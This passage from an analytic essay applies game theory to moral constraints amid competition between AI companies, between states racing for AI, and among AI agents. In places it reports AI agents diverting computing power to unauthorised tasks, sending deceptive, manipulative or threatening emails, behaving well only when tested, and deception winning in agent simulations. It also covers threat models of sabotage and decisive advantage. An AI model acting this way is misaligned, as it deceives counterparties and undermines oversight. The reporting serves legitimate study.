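The usual remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such prevention, but warns that the necessary control could bring tyranny or stagnation. How much control is needed depends partly on whether territory in space is easy to defend. A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that it is. If so, locusts could not use their faster growth to take what others already hold. Carlsmith is wary of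 being so confident about kinds of war that have never been fought.

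## Competition between AI companies

In the race models, whoever finishes first takes most of the prize. The leading AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may be in such a race if AI is about to take over its own development. But they also sell a product month after month to customers who can switch to a competitor, so a constraint that slows a company in the race may still help it in the market.

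### A growing market with restless customers

In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues tracked seven AI assistants using worldwide app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025. When one company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, and the researchers found little evidence that launches took users directly from the other leading assistants. OpenAI's ChatGPT had by far the most users. Google made little money directly from Gemini but used it to support the rest of its business. Anthropic's Claude had far fewer users but earned much more from each.

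In a market like this, a company can lose market share and still sell more. If its share falls from 50 to 40 per cent while the market doubles, its sales rise by 60 per cent. However, the study covers only phone apps, and a launch can coincide with growth without causing it. Businesses provide about 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the investment firm InterCapital. InterCapital puts the company's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, so sales to businesses were growing fast too.

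Customers buy AI services every month, but not always from the same supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Moonshot's Kimi some of its simpler work. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes this partly to several unpopular Claude models and to worries about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data.

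When customers can switch easily, a company benefits from good conduct that they can judge. A customer will notice if an AI agent deletes his files, but he is much less likely to notice, or pay to avoid, a slight increase in the risk that the developer takes with everybody's safety. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a similar split. Firms lose output when their AI agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, and prices discourage this. But each firm ignores its contribution to the risk of a loss that hits everyone. In the model, a small shift of spending from AI capacity to checking the agents can leave people better off if firms make it together.

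Dewatripont and Tirole showed that a supplier may be unable to keep its standards if it has to break even. Anthropic does not have to break even at the moment. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, though thezvi estimates that it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

### A skill left out of training

In October 2026, Moonshot released a model after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), from the news site The Next Web. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made.

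Even so, the model led the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on an independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone who downloads the model can also test its hacking skills, so this constraint is unusually easy to check. The 9.5 points give some idea of the option loss, but the response effect is unknown because there are no figures on whether the constraint brought Moonshot any customers.

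### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows the response effect more clearly. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and the company's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked the company to allow all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its reasons were partly practical, since it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

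Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Agencies including the Treasury dropped Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

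Under the accounting rule, the contract was a small option loss. It was worth at most about $100 million a year to a company that took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The response effect was potentially much larger. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the whole contract.

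In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had accepted the two restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. If the court is right, much of the damage came from defending the restrictions in public, and a company that kept them quietly might have lost only the contract.

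In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under another law. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on the majority's reading, a company "manipulates" its product when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, even with good intentions. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the rest of the government.

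According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and has said the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business. The government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. Even a complete victory might not bring the business back. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had finished about two thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, and the California ruling doesn't oblige it to use Claude.

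The honest trustee benefited from a visible rule because the truster wanted honesty. The Pentagon, however, wanted a supplier that would allow any lawful use, so signs of a conscience made Anthropic less attractive. The California court read the government as conceding that Anthropic could not have saved itself by accepting the terms at the last minute, because it might still have secretly altered Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A company that has shown a strong conscience may struggle to convince such a customer that it has set it aside.

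It is harder to tell whether the stand also won customers. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast during the dispute, but it had done so before, and the totals don't separate customers who admired the company from those who just wanted the model. Parts of the government wanted the model too. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, within two months of the president's order. A company with a more ordinary product might have lost much more by keeping the same two rules.

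### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's limits on military use were written into the contract, where anyone involved could read them, but outsiders have much more trouble checking how carefully a company conducts its research. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put the figure just below two and called a higher one plausible.

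METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility because Anthropic had given METR access. A company whose rule applies only above a threshold can partly decide when the rule takes effect, and outsiders can seldom tell how it made that decision.

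METR spent 11 weeks on the wider investigation and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details would show others how to go faster.

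McCandlish's argument is self-serving, but it may well be correct. An AI company may have to give away part of its lead to prove its restraint, whereas the trustee in the trust game lost nothing by proving his honesty. Letting inspectors see everything but publish only their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic has promised to let some inspectors work inside the company. For now, a rival deciding whether to hold back has an outside assessment of this depth for Anthropic but not for the other companies.

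### How long a lead lasts

A company that holds back on moral grounds loses less if nobody's lead lasts long. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Copying may help them catch up. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model.

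The gap may still have widened when measured in capability. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the whole frontier has doubled its pace, four to seven months now bring as much progress as eight to fourteen months did before.

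That condition is far from certain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the lag would equal about six to ten months of earlier progress, the same as at the start of 2025.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows, as in Gan's scenario. Such a lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop the others from reaching the same capabilities.

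### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety promises can include an exception for when competitors don't make the same ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase them. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

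The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar exception. The company reasoned that it would add little to a danger that a rival was about to create anyway. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing makes the same distinction. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

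These companies are behaving like conditional cooperators. A conditional promise protects a company from being the only one to hold back, but it depends on judging rivals correctly. If two companies each have a 10 per cent chance per year of wrongly deciding that the other has weakened its safeguards, the chance that neither does so within five years is 35 per cent.

OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival would limit the damage from a mistake if both companies adopted it. Suppose one company mistakenly lowers its safeguards from 10 to 6. The other may then lower its own to 7, but the first cannot use that as a reason to go lower, because it now has to stay above 7. If both companies matched each other instead, they would settle at 6, and the next mistake would take them lower.

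Many employees of these companies would rather have a rule that binds everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not support it.

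In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), from the news site Axios, the presidential adviser David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

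Looking at who would bear the cost of a law is a better test of the charge than looking at motives, because sincere and cynical companies can want the same law. When General Electric pressed for its rivals to face the American ban on bribery, it stood to gain whether or not it disapproved of bribes. Compulsory testing probably costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so Sacks has a point about that part of the plan.

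The waiting period is different, because it would affect whoever has the strongest model first. A wait of two to three months would use up about 30 to 75 per cent of a four-to-seven-month lead over any developer the law did not cover. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for such a wait.

### One prize or many?

Combining three of the conditions shows when a pact to slow down would hold. Suppose two selfish companies agree to slow down and face the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let w again be the weight on the next round, v the chance that a round of secret racing wins the whole contest, and q the chance that the rival notices the racing if it doesn't win.

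Racing brings 2 more than holding back in the current round. After that, the company gets 2 more in every round if it has won, 2 less in every round if its rival has noticed and stopped cooperating, and the same as before if neither has happened. The pact therefore holds if

w(1 − v)(1 + q) ≥ 1.

The table shows the result for companies with a w of 0.9.

| Chance that a rival notices secret racing (q) | The pact holds if the chance of outright victory (v) is at most |
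|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 10% | The pact never holds |

Inspection can therefore offset some, but not all, of the temptation of a final victory. A company that kept its word whatever the stakes would be an excellent partner at any value of v. But if v was high and its rival had no such scruples, the company would probably lose everything.

There is a serious case that v is rising. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and sees no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. A simple extrapolation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts full self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. As thezvi reads Anthropic's filing, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

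Anthropic had also not released the models behind the acceleration. A company that gains more from using its best model than from selling it has less reason to fear losing customers. This would weaken the main incentive for good conduct in today's market.

On the other side, the lead still changes hands. Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter, by thezvi's account, and was back in front a few months later. It also depends for computing power on companies that develop rival models. It plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. A company can hardly win everything while its rivals own so many of the computers it runs on, unless those rivals care more about earning its money than about stopping it.

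The evidence of acceleration also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and people still direct the research. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the pace of progress has only doubled, then either they overestimated the gain, something else is holding the research back, or, more worryingly, most of the effect is still to come.

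The companies still seem to be in a growing market with many rounds of competition to come, but the best evidence for this is getting old. The app-store study ends in December 2025, only two months into the period in which METR found the acceleration. Rules that customers value, such as honesty and careful handling of data, are probably still assets. A rule that makes a company slow its research when its competitors don't looks more like a handicap, and a larger one if the prize is becoming impossible to share.

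Whether AI companies expect a single winner may matter before anyone knows if there will be one. Companies that wrongly expect a single winner would have the same reason to drop their moral constraints as companies that expect one correctly. European leaders made a similar mistake in 1914, when they misjudged their weapons.

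## Competition between states over advanced AI

A company that falls behind in AI may lose its customers, but a state could lose its independence if the leading state gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival. Whether AI could produce such a lead therefore strongly affects how much a state risks by developing AI cautiously, keeping its promises or refusing to strike first.

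### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that a small lead compounds as AI speeds up its own development, and that the leader can then use its AI to design weapons that nobody can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. He expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs.

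The Aztecs could not retaliate against Spain, but a nuclear power could probably retaliate against a state that led in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Coates and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani on how hard it would be to escape that retaliation. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's 200 missiles, the leading state would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one, assuming that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. But a hacker who exploited a flaw in the network that carries launch orders could disable all the missiles at once, so hacking may be a more serious threat to a nuclear deterrent than interceptors.

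*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects further doubts. Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. Even brilliant designs also have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. But Rendall and colleagues don't accept Fearon's suggestion that we can discount a superintelligence because we can't conceive of it. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

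These doubts are more likely to restrain a leader than to reassure its rivals. A leader would want to be almost certain of success before attacking a nuclear power, but a rival that fears for its survival may act on a much smaller chance that such an attack would succeed.

### When an economic lead lasts

An economic lead might last even if a military one is out of reach. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two blocs for the research organisation RAND. One of them starts with a temporary lead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI and in hardware. Let x be its lead in quality and z its lead in use, both as logarithms. If hardware is plentiful, then after the head start ends the two leads change at the rates

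dx/dt = λ₁x + βz and dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z.

A negative λ means that a lead fades as the other bloc catches up. β measures how much using AI helps to improve it, and ρ how much better AI encourages wider use. Even if both λs are negative, the leads reinforce each other and grow when

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

For example, if both λs are −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the leads fade if β and ρ are both 0.1 and grow if both are 0.9. When hardware is scarce, the leader can get a similar effect by spending its extra income on chips and data centres. If AI improves itself faster than rivals can imitate it, λ₁ is positive and the lead in quality grows even without wider use.

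Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with head starts of 3 to 24 months and a wide range of values for the other parameters. The blocs converged in about 21 per cent of the runs, while in 51 per cent the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Longer head starts widened the gap but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

These shares depend on how Sytsma sampled λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs had a self-reinforcing lead in technology. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. I calculate from these figures that roughly 78 per cent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others.

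A moral rule that delays a state's AI programme could therefore put it at a very small or a very large disadvantage. Suppose the delay leaves a rival with AI that is 10 per cent better, and consider only the effect of λ₁. If λ₁ is −0.14, the gap halves every five years and the rival is 0.6 per cent ahead after 20 years. If λ₁ is 0.1, the rival's AI is twice as good by then, and if λ₁ is 0.2, it is about 180 times as good. At 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range, the ratio would have more than 900 digits, so growth could not continue at that rate for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could level off at a large size instead of growing endlessly.

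The model also gives a nervous follower a reason to act early, because a follower that waits for proof that AI is improving itself may act too late. Sytsma tested a package of measures against the leader, including tight controls on advanced chips, that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 per cent of runs with it.

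Sytsma acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap in income would not by itself let the leading state dictate terms. North Korea's economy is less than a hundredth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons still make it dangerous to attack. The model also leaves out alliances and the possibility that the leading state loses control of its AI.

### Attacking a rival's data centres

A follower that expects to lose its independence might try to stop the leader first. Suppose peace is worth 3 to the follower and a preventive attack lowers that to 1, as conflict did in earlier examples. Losing its independence is worse than anything in those examples, so let it be worth −7. If x is now the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it against the follower, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, attacking pays if

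10sx > 2.

An attack that is certain to work is worthwhile once x exceeds 20 per cent. If it has an even chance of working, x must exceed 40 per cent. If s, the chance that it works, is below 20 per cent, attacking is never worthwhile.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes x look small, and cyberattacks might fail, which makes s small. Bombing data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. If the follower lost 8 instead of 2 by attacking, x would have to exceed 80 per cent even if success were certain. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and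 whose status China disputes.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage is meant to keep competition between states stable. A state considering a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres, so it would not make the attempt.

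Myerson's formula implies that the threat of sabotage deters racing only to the extent that racing makes sabotage more likely than restraint does. Rivals must therefore be able to tell a dash for superintelligence from ordinary commercial research. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. If rivals are almost as likely to sabotage a cautious project as a reckless one, caution offers little protection.

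A state with a strict rule against striking first could not carry out a threat to destroy a rival's data centre, because building one is not an attack. The rule would encourage a rival that races out of ambition, but it might calm one that races out of fear, since it would no longer need to finish before somebody destroyed its work.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rational states may deploy advanced AI even when they expect to lose by doing so. Two states compete to deploy first, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of AI that works, π the chance that it works, D the loss that each state suffers in a disaster and I the cost of deployment. The two states then expect

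first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

A disaster would hurt both states equally, so its harm, D, cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But the expected payoff from going first is positive only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it rush to deploy at an expected loss.

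The table applies these formulas with π at 0.8 and I at 1. The last row is an addition to Tan's model.

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first beats going second if V exceeds | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Going first brings a positive payoff if V exceeds | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Payoff from going first if V = 2 | −1.4 | −19.4 |
| Payoff from going second if V = 2 | −2 | −20 |
| Going first beats waiting if the rival's chance of deploying exceeds | 70% | 97% |

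Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. The second row then gives the threshold for striking, which rises with D. In the AI race, a state that waits still suffers if its rival's AI goes wrong.

But it suffers only if the rival actually deploys. The comparison between going first and going second leaves out the possibility that neither state goes. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than −1.4. The game is then a stag hunt, like the "Trust" world of Roussel and colleagues. If q is the chance that the rival will deploy, going first beats waiting only when

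q > 1 − (πV − I)/((1 − π)D).

As D grows, this threshold approaches 100 per cent, so a larger disaster does give states more reason to wait unless they are sure that the rival will deploy. Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy by considering only races already under way, and accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from ready would start weighing the danger again. Tan also predicts that a frightening accident would do little to slow a race. That follows if somebody is certain to deploy, but not if both sides could still hold back.

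A visible rule against deploying unsafe AI can be very valuable here. Suppose V is 2, D is 10, and mutual fear would otherwise make both states rush, with an even chance of being first. Each would expect −1.7. If one state has such a rule and the other believes it, the other has nothing to fear and waits too, so both get 0. But if V is 5, going first brings 1, so the rival deploys anyway. The state with the rule then gets −2 instead of the −0.5 it could expect from racing.

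The cancellation also requires both states' AI to be equally safe. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 70 per cent, going first reduces the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. This adds 1 to the value of going first when D is 10, and 10 when D is 100. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". The states most worried about disaster may therefore be in the greatest hurry. If each thinks its own AI is safer, at least one of them is wrong. A state that thinks its rival is more careful has the opposite incentive, so a visibly careful state can make its rival less eager to win.

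Tan proposes either penalising whoever deploys unsafe AI or sharing the prize. With D at 10, the loser would have to receive 40 per cent of the prize to stop the states from deploying earlier than would be best for them jointly. As in the Subversion world, the states would have to trust the winner to hand over the loser's share.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Aschenbrenner's plan has the same difficulty. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on its own AI.

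Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten a rival's survival even if AI made this easy. The aim is to protect the United States, because a rival that fears for its survival may attack before the American lead becomes decisive.

States often try to make promises believable with *costly signals*, expenses or risks that they take on to show they mean what they say. Money spent up front does not work well as a signal here, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to any American government, and an aggressive one expects another 50 from dominating its rival. A government with good intentions would pay 4 to reassure the rival, but an aggressive one has even more reason to pay, since it needs peace until it is strong enough to dominate.

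A penalty for breaking the commitment is more promising, but it would have to exceed 50. Losing a good reputation might matter too little to a state that has already won. Patell and Guest suggest, more speculatively, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

Two problems weaken all such signals. One, which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*, is that a cost that looks large today may look trivial to a state with advanced AI. A deposit worth a tenth of national income would be worth only a hundredth after the economy had grown tenfold. The other, the *type-shift problem*, is that a state's intentions can change when its government changes or when power changes the people who hold it. If each election has a 10 per cent chance of producing a government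 that would use a decisive advantage against a rival, the chance that at least one of four elections will do so is 34 per cent.

A moral rule would help with the first problem, because leaders who would keep their word no matter what they could gain by breaking it do not need a penalty of more than 50. The second problem is much harder because, as Jervis noted, leaders cannot bind their successors. The rival also cannot learn much from how today's leaders behave, because none of them has ever held that much power.

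Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make aggression impossible rather than just less attractive. The United States might build AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A rival would need to check that the AI really refuses, that nobody has retrained it, and that there is no other system in a secret data centre. An AI that refuses to help with conquest might still invent something useful for conquest, or help build a successor that does not refuse. The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose would not help persuade a rival that such limits would last.

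Milder measures include giving Congress more say over the use of force and appointing officials with a record of restraint. Even mild measures can backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way.

Restraint becomes easier if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is coming. In the earlier example, a follower sure that its attack would work held back as long as it saw no more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader would gain a decisive advantage and use it. The table separates the chance that the leader gains the advantage from the chance that it then uses it.

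| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of aggressive use that the follower will tolerate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | Any |

If the follower is certain that the leader will gain the advantage, the leader has to convince it that aggression is unlikely. If the follower puts the chance of that advantage at one in four, even a rather weak promise is enough. Patell and Guest add that the promise may need to hold only until the follower catches up.

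But uncertainty can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states that judge each other's AI differently might both expect to win a war.

### What restraint costs when states expect a race

Some of the conditions that favour restraint already hold between the United States and China. The two countries deal with each other repeatedly, both have nuclear weapons, and both would suffer if either lost control of a superintelligence. But neither can easily see what the other's AI projects are for, and it is still disputed whether the winner would take everything.

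China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, it does not talk or act as though it is. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". China could have a secret programme, but American policy should not assume that it does.

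Under Tan's payoffs, a rule of caution can be worth having even if the rival probably won't believe it. When V is 2 and D is 10, a state with such a rule gets −2 if its rival does not believe it, which is 0.3 less than the −1.7 it could expect from racing. If the rival does believe it, the state does 1.7 better than by racing, so the rule is worth having if the chance of being believed is above 15 per cent. When D is 100, the loss is still 0.3 but the gain is 19.7, so a chance above 1.5 per cent is enough. The loss does not grow with D because of the same cancellation that makes racing look inevitable.

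The states may also think that the loser of the race will lose its independence, and count this as a further loss of 7 if the winner's AI works. Following the rule then leaves a state 3.1 worse off if its rival does not believe it and 4.5 better off if the rival does, so the chance of being believed must be above 41 per cent to make this worthwhile. The states' beliefs alone raise the threshold, so states that believe in a decisive advantage will demand much more evidence before they hold back, even if such an advantage is in fact impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join a race simply because Americans keep saying that there is one.

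## Dealings among AI agents

States have trouble finding out what a rival's AI project is for. An AI agent that buys and sells for its user is easier to examine, because it leaves emails, payment records and sometimes readable code. A user whom it cheats can usually absorb the loss and go elsewhere. These conditions should favour agents with moral constraints, but only if other agents can tell which ones are constrained and cheats can't start again under a new name.

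### What one agent can learn about another

Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so a buyer can know a lot about a seller it has never met. Copies also share a reputation. Suppose a company runs N copies of a seller, and all of them lose their next deal whenever somebody notices one cheating. In the trust game, a seller gains 2 more by cheating than by delivering, and an honest seller loses 2 when it misses a deal. If q is the chance that somebody notices, the company's expected loss from cheating is greater than its gain when qN exceeds 1. With 1,000 copies, this happens when the chance of being noticed is above one in a thousand.

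But if each copy works for a different user, a user can keep the money his copy makes by cheating while the others share the loss. He may therefore tell his copy to cheat even if its developer would much rather he didn't.

A model's developer is also a poor guide to how the model will behave. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) used a language model and simulation records to classify 2,583 emails between simulated AI shopkeepers. They labelled 12.6 per cent as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. The average rates for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all between 11 and 15 per cent, but the rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent.

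Under the A2A protocol, a standard that lets agents from different developers communicate, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. The card helps buyers find a seller but doesn't show whether the seller is honest, since a dishonest seller can publish the same list. Test results are better evidence of conduct, unless the model can tell when it is being tested. Such a model could behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's software fully controlled emissions only during inspections.

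### Agents that read each other's code

A short program can be easier to judge than the model that wrote it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

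If trusters in the trust game relied on readings that were 88 per cent accurate, an honest program would receive an average payoff of 2.76 and a dishonest one 1.48. The honest program would do better at any accuracy above two thirds. However, nobody had written those 239 strategies to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write their own programs to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All the agents ran on the model Kimi K2, but some were instructed to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one.

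All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative agents, which the other two exploited moderately. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the types that earned more became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced the other two types.

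The constraint therefore survived in one game and lost in the other, although agents could read their opponents' code in both. One likely reason is that tit for tat is easy to program, while retaliating on a grid takes planning. The agents' programs also soon relied less on each other's code and more on past moves, so repeated play may have protected the cooperative agents more than readable code did.

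*Evolving Deception* (2026) tested agents in a setting where false claims were much harder to detect. The agents bid for a client's job, and the client saw their public statements but not the private profiles that would have exposed a lie. As the agents adapted, deception became the winning strategy.

### Varying the chance of another round

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which each round had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of being the last. Cooperation could benefit selfish players in the first two cases but not in the third, because they need at least an even chance of another round to gain from it. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as the chance of ending rose, and at 75 per cent it always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent.

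This kind of niceness is a handicap against Gemini when the game is likely to end, though two such models would do well together.

Better records do not always help either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two or three copies of the same model played together with a 99 per cent chance of another round, which should make cooperation easy to sustain. But a longer memory of past moves made them less cooperative. Perhaps an agent that can recall every old defection finds it harder to return to cooperation, like two tit-for-tat players who keep retaliating after one defects by accident.

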